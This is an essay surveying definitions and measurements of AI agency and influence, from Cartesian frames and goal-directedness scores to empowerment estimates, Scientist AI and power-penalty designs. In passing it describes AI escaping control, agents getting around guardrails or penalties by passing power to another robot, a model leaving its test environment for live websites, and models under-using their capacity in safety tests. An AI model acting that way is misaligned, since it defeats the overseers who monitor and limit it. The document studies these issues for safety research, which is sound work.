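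When influence is measured by comparing interventions, different people's influence over an outcome doesn't have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a vault opens only if Anna and Ben both turn their keys. Anna turns hers on 99 percent of mornings, and Ben independently turns his on half of them. Making Anna turn her key, rather than not turn it, raises the chance that the vault opens from 0 to 0.5. Doing the same with Ben raises it from 0 to 0.99. Ben therefore has almost twice as much influence as Anna, because she nearly always turns her key and he turns his only half the time. If Anna became less reliable, Ben's influence would fall even if his own behavior stayed the same.

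### People as working parts

Flint also imagines removing causes, but he doesn't try to divide the credit. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, he claims that every powerful system people have built so far uses humans as building blocks. We can test this by imagining that all the people in a system disappear and asking whether it would stay powerful. A court wouldn't. A search engine is less obvious because it can answer a single query without human involvement. But people maintain its software, data centres, generators and routers, and Flint counts everything the system needs to stay powerful, however indirectly.

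Some machines would carry on, such as the Clock of the Long Now, which is meant to run for ten thousand years. But Flint denies that the clock has power in its own right because, like the Curiosity rover, it influences the future only through people, in this case those who look at it and discuss it. A robot vacuum would also carry on until its dustbin was full or the electricity grid failed, but it has no power to begin with, because hardly anything outside the flat depends on it.

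A dam may be a counterexample to Flint's claim. If every engineer disappeared, a large dam could still hold back a lake for decades, and a few metres of extra height could determine which villages were under water. But the dam wouldn't repair its own cracks or adjust to heavier rain. The claim is therefore more convincing if "power" means the ability to steer than if it means any kind of influence.

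The claim also doesn't show that a court's influence belongs to its people, since courts would stop working without soil bacteria too, because everyone in them would starve. The test can identify something new, a system that would keep its power if everyone in it disappeared. Flint expects AI to make such systems possible, either as goal-directed agents or through the gradual automation of factories, government offices, finance and eventually courts. He adds that people can't improve human minds by trial and error as they improve aeroplanes, so every powerful system today has parts that people can't redesign. A system without human parts could improve at every level, and Flint expects this to increase human power quickly, at least for a time.

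*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose much of their influence if institutions no longer needed them. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on human work. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people in its security forces, and they can refuse orders. If machines took over this work, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if no machine tried to seize power.

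The vault helps explain how this could happen. A single clerk has almost no influence over a court, because a clerk who resigns is easy to replace. But the clerks together do have influence, like the holder of one of the vault's keys, because the court can't function without them. Once software can do their work, they lose that influence, even if they all keep their jobs and titles.

Being necessary isn't enough to give people influence. Enslaved workers were necessary to a plantation but had very little say in how it was run, because the owner could punish anyone who stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things while depending on people, although they think a system that depends on people eventually collapses if it fails to meet basic human needs.

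Kulveit and colleagues' best real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and therefore depends less on its citizens' taxes. The example is suggestive, but Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, probably because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. Strong institutions might therefore protect people long after their labour stops being necessary. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that one institution may not be able to make up for another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on the market but more on the state.

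### What the agent model leaves out

In *Beware over use of the agent model*, Flint objects that the agent model treats the separation between agent and environment as fundamental. The model leaves out the physical details of the sensors, the motors and the computer that runs the agent's algorithm. Flint accepts that every good model leaves things out, but he worries that people who use only one model stop noticing which features belong to the model and which to the world, much as someone who successfully modelled a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump might forget that the two differ.

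The fixed boundary can lead an engineer to perfect a vacuum's decision algorithm while neglecting the dust that will cover its sensors. Where we draw the boundary also affects who seems to have influence. If we draw it around the vacuum, its owner and maker become part of the environment, along with the carpet.

Flint also criticises the assumption that an agent follows a fixed policy. This is a good approximation for a vacuum that runs the same program every day, but people change. A woman who puts off her tax return may think she will be just as able to decide to do it next month. But she might forget, and each delay strengthens her habit of putting things off. An AI that tried to work out a child's values while assuming they never change would make a similar mistake, and might plan her adult life around what she wanted at five.

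The assumption of a fixed policy also hides the influence that designers can keep after they switch a machine on. If a vacuum's maker can send it new software every month, the maker still influences what it does, and a mistake on the first day needn't be permanent. Without such updates, designers would have to solve every problem in advance.

The agent model can handle an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns if we treat its learning rule as fixed. This works for many machines, but not if something alters the learning rule or damages the computer that runs it. Flint argues that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems about learning and planning no longer apply.

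### Moving the boundary

One of Flint's readers suggested Cartesian frames as an alternative, because they let us divide a situation into an agent and an environment without treating the division as fundamental. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of options the agent can choose from, E is the set of states the environment could be in, and a · e is the outcome if the agent chooses a while the environment is in state e. We can write a small frame as a table. If Anna is the agent and Ben is part of her environment, the frame for the vault is:

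| | Ben turns his key | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anna turns her key | Open | Shut |
| Anna doesn't | Shut | Shut |

Anna can guarantee that the vault stays shut, but not that it opens. We can also treat Anna and Ben as a single agent by moving Ben's choice from the environment into the agent, which Garrabrant and colleagues call internalizing. The pair has four combinations of choices, three of which leave the vault shut. The framework treats options that always have the same outcome as equivalent, so the pair has two distinct options, open and shut, and can guarantee either. Moving a choice from the agent into the environment is called externalizing.

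Moving the boundary doesn't change what the keys do, but it shows that either person can prevent the opening while both are needed to cause it. This tells us more than giving each person half the credit.

In this framework, Anna is a *subagent* of the pair. An assistant can be a subagent of both a sales department and the company that department belongs to, but not of the finance department. A person's later self can also be a subagent of their earlier self. If a driver choosing between a seaside road, a highway and a country road commits to avoiding the country road, the driver with two options left is a subagent of the driver who had three.

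The reader who suggested Cartesian frames also proposed combining them with Flint's optimizing systems. An agent would count as steering if it chose an option a for which a · e fell within the target for a large set of environments e. Unlike Flint's definition, this would connect steering to a particular agent.

The framework doesn't determine which boundary to draw. It also doesn't yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for future work, so it can show that Anna and Ben have the same kind of control but not that Ben has almost twice as much influence.

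### Whether agency depends on the frame

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency at all depends on choices like these. Their reference frame is more than a boundary. It also includes a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The argument runs as follows:

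1. A system has agency if it is an individual, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. This builds on the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed.
2. What counts as the individual depends on the boundary. When someone uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program, we can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.
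3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model. With one choice of variables the model may contain an agent, and with another it may not.
4. Whether a system has a meaningful goal depends on a further principle. If every outcome were worth zero, any behaviour at all would be optimal, so behaviour alone can't reveal what a system is trying to achieve.
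5. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A policy that gives different responses to different inputs seems adaptive, but it also seems fixed, because it always gives the same response to the same input.
6. Whether a system has agency therefore depends on the frame.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically, without defining a frame mathematically or giving a formal proof. Their conclusion is also stronger than their premises justify. Premise 3 is only that the choice of variables matters in some cases, and premise 5 is about many systems, not all. If a system failed one condition in every reasonable frame, or met every condition in all of them, its agency wouldn't depend on which reasonable frame we chose. They make a good case that a thermostat's agency depends on the frame, but they don't show the same for a person or a rock, unless we accept frames that nobody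 has any reason to use.

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depended on a frame, it would be a property of a perspective rather than of the system itself, and so not objective. One could reply that velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger walking forwards at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. People on the train and on the platform can agree on both figures. Agency could likewise be objective without being a property of the system alone.

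This answers the objection as Kagan and colleagues put it, but velocity is easier to convert between frames than agency is. We can convert a passenger's velocity from the train's frame to the ground's by adding the velocity of the train, and the difference between two passengers' velocities is the same in both frames. Internalizing and externalizing do something similar for boundaries by moving choices across the boundary without changing what any combination of choices leads to. But if one person thinks a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and another thinks it wants nothing, no known formula converts one description into the other. In physics, all steadily moving frames are also equally good, whereas some descriptions of agents are much better than others at predicting what the agents do. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by their power to predict or explain, but leave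 open how to do this.

Kagan and colleagues face the same difficulty, since whether a system changes its own rule or follows a larger fixed one depends on how we describe it. Influence has less of this problem. People can disagree about which comparison to make, but once we have specified the system, the actions to compare, the later outcome and the circumstances that may vary, how much the actions change the outcome doesn't depend on who calculates it.

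### Agency as a relation between people

Some sociologists and anthropologists deny that agency belongs to any single system. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, as part of holding one another accountable. On this view it makes no sense to say that an AI model's agency is increasing, because agency isn't a quantity inside the model.

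The anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent can have a right or a duty to act. Both can be spread over several people and machines. Someone who walks into a cyclist is personally accountable, but if a self-driving car hits the cyclist, it is much less clear whether the person behind the wheel or the manufacturer is accountable.

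Timaite and Castelle looked at six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included controlling behaviour and designing it for a purpose, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will exploit this omission by calling their products agents and blaming the products. They therefore recommend that society license AI agents for limited purposes, as California has done with self-driving cars, and California can also withdraw its permission. The sociologist Bruno Latour's view that anything that makes a difference is an actor resembles the account of agency as impact. Timaite and Castelle are wary of his view because it can obscure which people have power and should answer for how they use it.

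The relational view helps us decide who should pay when a vacuum breaks a vase, which we can't do by comparing interventions, but it is less useful for working out what the future depends on. A machine that turned the continents into copies of itself would have enormous influence even if nobody treated it as accountable.

But the relational view does explain much of the influence people have. A judge can free a prisoner by signing a piece of paper, but only because the guards treat the signature as an order. If they stopped, the signature would have no effect. A causal model can include the guards' attitude as a variable, so influence can depend on relations between people and still be measurable.

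### Agents made of separate parts

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to act. A person normally has all four, but different people or machines can supply them. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma may supply everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes. An AI system could take its goal from a written instruction and its plan from a language model, and carry out the plan with ordinary software. In principle, the planner could be very capable without wanting anything, although training might accidentally give it goals of its own, or its developers might add some deliberately. One of the essay's authors later said that it raises many more questions than it answers.

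Suppose such a system buys up houses in a district. Removing the instruction, the planner or the purchasing software would stop the purchases, so removal shows only that each part is necessary. Replacing a part is more informative. If a different planner with the same instruction bought the same houses, the choice of houses probably came from the instruction. If it bought shops instead, the first planner greatly influenced what happened to the district, even though someone else supplied the goal.

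## Finding and designing machines with large influence

Replacing one planner with another can show how much the first influenced a district, but a comparison made after the houses have changed hands comes too late for the people who lived in them. A precise definition of influence would be more useful if it worked in advance, because regulators and developers want to recognise a machine that could shape much of the future before it does so, and engineers want to build useful machines that lack this ability.

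Flint defines an AI by its eventual influence on a much larger region. We can't use this definition to recognize such a machine early, because we have to wait to see what happens to the region. Until then, we can't use it to distinguish a machine that is about to reshape a continent from a microwave oven. Early recognition has to rely on evidence available beforehand, such as how a machine behaves in small tests or how it works inside.

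### Agents and devices

Most tests of behaviour start from Dennett's idea that people predict what things will do by adopting different stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a thing's behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, since a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts that a calculator has no goals apart from its user's, but finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

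*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the choice between these stances into a calculation. In its terms, describing a system as a device means giving a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and describing it as an agent means giving a goal that it pursues. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes AlphaGo's moves only reacts to the board, but it is much simpler to describe as an agent whose goal is to win than as a device, which would take an enormous list of numbers.

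The calculation has three steps:

1. List the possible devices, give each a weight, and calculate the weighted average probability that they would produce the observed behaviour. Call this M(device).
2. Do the same for the possible agents, with one entry for each goal, to get M(agent).
3. Treat the two kinds of explanation as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

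Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one particular balloon and usually steps along a shortest route to it. Both devices and agents can make mistakes.

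For each explanation, the table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it assigned to the behaviour. Lower values are better, and each difference of 1 between two explanations multiplies the odds in favour of the lower one by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
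| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92 percent) |

The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The long route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's because that balloon is hard enough to reach that a device would be unlikely to get there by accident.

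The results in the last two rows depend heavily on which explanations one considers. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that switch goals. Without them, the loss of the agent explanation rises to 92.14, and the device explanation fits better. For the random triangle, giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 yields a loss of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than that of either explanation. The 92 percent therefore means only that the device explanation fits less badly than the agent explanation.

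Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. In principle, the list of devices could include every computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. But some of those programs simulate an agent, so the device explanation could be worse than the agent explanation by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the simulator. The researchers suggest also giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

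This test can classify a system after a few dozen harmless steps, and it would exclude a supernova, because physics predicts the explosion far better than any goal does. But the test detects goals and doesn't measure influence. A triangle that flies straight to a balloon affects nothing else. The machine that turns rock into copies of itself follows a fixed rule and would probably count as a device, so a regulator who inspected only agents would miss it.

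### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the choice between two labels with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it is trying to achieve that outcome predicts its behaviour better than chance.

To calculate it, one needs a prediction of what a system with a given goal would do. Assuming perfect behaviour would be unfair to clumsy agents, so for each possible level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves that level. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision in situation s, it chooses action a with probability

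π_β(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, s)),

where U is the expected value of the outcome, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β represents competence. If β is zero the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is then:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/number of actions)].

The average covers what the system actually does, and for a series of decisions one adds up the terms.

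In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives the mouse an 80 percent chance of moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away from it also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

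MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any outcome it can't affect, so goal-directedness in their sense requires influence. By this measure, a football fan who wears a lucky shirt to every match isn't goal-directed towards victory, however much he wants it, if the shirt doesn't affect the result.

Another of their theorems lets evaluators find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the distant outcome. If everything a decision does to next week happens through its effects on tomorrow, the machine scores at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. But evaluators have to measure everything about tomorrow that affects next week. If they missed a bank account that the machine had opened, the theorem wouldn't guarantee anything.

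They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a walker starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right one without falling off a cliff along the top edge. At each step, wind has a 30 percent chance of pushing the walker one extra square up. The walker gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling, and loses 1 for every other square. As they made the walker choose more of its moves at random, its score on the measure fell towards zero.

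They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, while keeping the walker's behaviour optimal. Its score for the official goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they used a small neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the moves, the score stayed high. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved like a walker whose goal included only those squares. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether it would also have accepted the others.

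Side effects cause a similar problem. The bacteria that oxygenated the atmosphere produced oxygen whenever they photosynthesised, so "they want more oxygen" might predict their behaviour about as well as "they want energy". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as *Discovering Agents* does, might distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them. They also concede that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if the policies lead to different situations.

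The result also depends on which outcomes one measures. Any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards performing the actions it performs, so it would be pointless to score a language model on how goal-directed it is towards producing its own text. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That goes too far if it means the score is arbitrary, since two people who agree on the goals, the actions and the environment will calculate the same number. But people may well disagree about which goals to consider, and a machine could be pursuing one that none of them thought of.

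### Measurements on language models

How well a language model does on a task depends both on its abilities and on how fully it uses them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best. The tests use simulated blocks 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. If a model's abilities would allow 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16, it scores 1/2.

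Models can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement of a 10-centimetre block is typically wrong by about a centimetre. Averaging four measurements halves the error. To find out how well a model could do the whole task, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part separately, such as estimating the height of one block, then simulated the whole task assuming it did each part just as well. In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, or build such towers while the simulation replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

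They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

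These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the simulation's replies. It also measured only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions, not any goals it may have acquired in training. But when estimating a model's influence, it is important to distinguish its capacity from how much of that capacity it uses. If a model doesn't use its full capacity in a safety test, the test will underestimate what it could do.

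Newer models can also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct, valid items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three out of nine 100-item tasks in each condition. In separate experiments, Cai and colleagues found that adding software to track progress made agents much more likely to finish.

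Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure influence more directly. Their *effective empowerment* is the average information, in bits, that an agent's next action carries about a later state, given the current one:

effective empowerment = average over s of I(action; later state | s).

This measure uses the actions that the agent tends to choose, whereas ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over everything the agent could do. It therefore measures the influence an agent exercises, so an agent that could delete a database but never does would get no credit for the option. *Active Inference* uses the term "true empowerment" for what an agent can actually do, as opposed to what the environment permits or what the agent believes it can do, and describes it as the ideal thing to measure.

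Agents that use language can describe one situation in countless ways, so counting states doesn't work. Song and colleagues turn each description into a list of numbers and train neural networks to distinguish the states that followed an action from states taken from other runs. In small puzzles where they could calculate empowerment directly, the estimated and calculated rankings of states agreed closely, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

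They also tested agents on simulated websites. In one experiment, an agent could reach a shop's administration pages only by finding a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The measure detected when the agent gained access to much more of its surroundings, without being programmed to treat logging in as important. A developer could use it to raise an alarm before the agent did anything with its new access.

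But the measure can also give high scores for noise rather than control. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models scored higher because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. In another test, 40 percent of the runs by a model called Qwen left the simulation for live websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated its score, because the model was failing at its task. A measure of influence, however, should detect when an agent leaves its test environment. The score can't show whether the agent changed anything on those websites or only read different pages.

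In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also look inside a model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal on a grid that it could see in full. It chose an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on grids of 7 by 7 squares and 78.7 percent of the time on grids of 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but adding a key that opened nothing did. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

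They then trained small networks to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions got about 70 percent of squares right and usually put the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on its reconstructed map, so many of its failures may come from a poor map and not from a lack of effort. Some of these moves must match the map by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the single most likely reconstruction did. When they altered the activity in one layer at the places where they had read the map, what the model did didn't change, so they haven't shown that it relies on this map to choose its moves.

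### Long tasks and long reach

Evaluators pay more attention to a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates time horizons by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, not the model.

A longer time horizon makes greater influence possible, since founding a company or running an election campaign takes months of connected work. But the length of a task doesn't determine how many people it affects. A mathematical proof that would take an expert a week may affect nobody, while a system that can operate one valve could cut off a city's water in a second. The time horizon also doesn't measure a model's access, since two copies of the same model have the same time horizon even if one runs on an isolated computer and the other manages a power grid.

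*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, reports that nobody yet knows how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and plans. The survey describes this as the most consequential open question about measurement it found. If the harness contributes much of the ability, a test of the model alone may miss what someone could do with the same model a month later, using a better harness.

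Another approach rates a system's intentions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law about intent. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 4 directs itself across different contexts. Such levels could serve as thresholds for regulation. But a level 4 system with no access to anything important may have less influence than an obedient level 1 system that controls a port.

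To estimate a system's influence in advance, evaluators would therefore need to know at least what it can do, how persistently it pursues a goal, and what it can reach. They can't determine its reach from the design alone, because a machine's actual reach can differ from what its developers intended. In 2026, for example, laboratories reported that agents under test had affected outside systems, as in the July attack on the website Hugging Face that Levine mentions.

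### Leaving out part of an agent

The second use of a definition is to build machines without the capacity for large influence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three pillars, each of which comes in degrees:

- *affordances*, the actions a system can take and how much freedom it has in choosing them;
- *goal-directedness*, its preference for some outcomes over others;
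- *intelligence*, its ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most dangers of this kind. A self-driving car, for example, has goals and can act, but knows little about anything except driving.

Their proposal, called *Scientist AI*, keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two pillars. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data, with a probability for each. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true. Given the world model, every question has one correct probability, so an ideal version of the system cannot choose a different output to influence what happens. It also has no lasting goals and no memory of earlier questions.

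Bengio and colleagues compare this with an ordinary classifier, which has no preferences if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. If its designers count mistakes about one category twice as heavily, they have given it a preference. A chess program also has a preference for winning over losing.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" suggests using Scientist AI to help with research and as a guardrail for other machines. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it supervised, or the agent might find a way around it.

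A user can still restore the agency that the designers left out. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then does it. The user supplies the goal and the program acts, so the combination is an agent. The researchers would have a second copy of the system refuse dangerous questions, though someone who wanted an agent could presumably remove that copy. They acknowledge that technical measures aren't enough without laws and treaties.

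A machine can also have a large influence without any goals. If millions of people read a forecast that a candidate will lose, some may stay at home, which may help make the forecast true. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or affects nothing, so that its answers can't depend on their own consequences. But people would still read the answers, and different answers could change the election. The design would therefore do more to prevent the system from steering events than to prevent it from influencing them.

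Real versions would also only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect these errors to shrink as computing power grows, while they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception. It is harder to say whether the remaining errors would be harmless. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but errors that consistently favoured one outcome would act much like a preference.

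### Penalising changes in power

Instead of removing a pillar, designers could let a machine act but give it a reason not to gain power. Alexander Turner, the first author of the theorems about POWER, and other researchers made an older proposal of this kind, called *attainable utility preservation*. The machine gets a list of extra goals that nobody actually wants it to pursue. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each of them afterwards, and compares this with how well it could achieve them if it did nothing. Its reward becomes:

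R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

R is the reward for the machine's real task, Qᵢ is how well it could achieve extra goal i, and λ determines how heavily changes in Qᵢ are penalized. Suppose a cleaning robot finds a master key, and its extra goals are to visit each room. If taking the key raises its average score on these goals from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.7λ. Mopping the floor hardly changes where the robot can go, so the penalty for it is almost zero. The penalty also applies when scores fall, which discourages the robot from breaking things it might need for other goals.

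This proposal fits the idea of agency as a capacity better than a penalty on side effects would, because it penalizes the robot for taking the key even if the robot never opens a door. But the robot will do nothing useful if λ is too high, and will take the key if λ is too low. "Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for some machines, since a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash.

The penalty also covers only what the machine itself could achieve. A robot might flood a neighbouring valley without changing its prospects, if none of its extra goals involved the valley. It might also give the master key to a second robot that pays no penalty. The first robot's abilities would stay the same, but the two robots together would gain access to the whole building.

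A more recent proposal measures the power of people instead. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes machines that try to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and to distribute this ability fairly among individuals and over time. Such a machine would register a flood in the valley, because the people there would lose most of their options. According to the paper, it would probably offer people many choices but not an overwhelming number, and consider carefully whether to offer harmful ones. The proposal doesn't yet deal with the power some people have over what others can achieve. This is a large gap, since giving a landlord more options often leaves a tenant with fewer.

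This proposal also drops the aim of keeping the machine's own influence small. The paper treats it as debatable whether a robot that seeks power is a problem if human power grows along with it. A machine that gave everyone in a district better schools, safer streets and cheaper loans might leave them all with more power, but it would also be one of the main things the district's future depended on.
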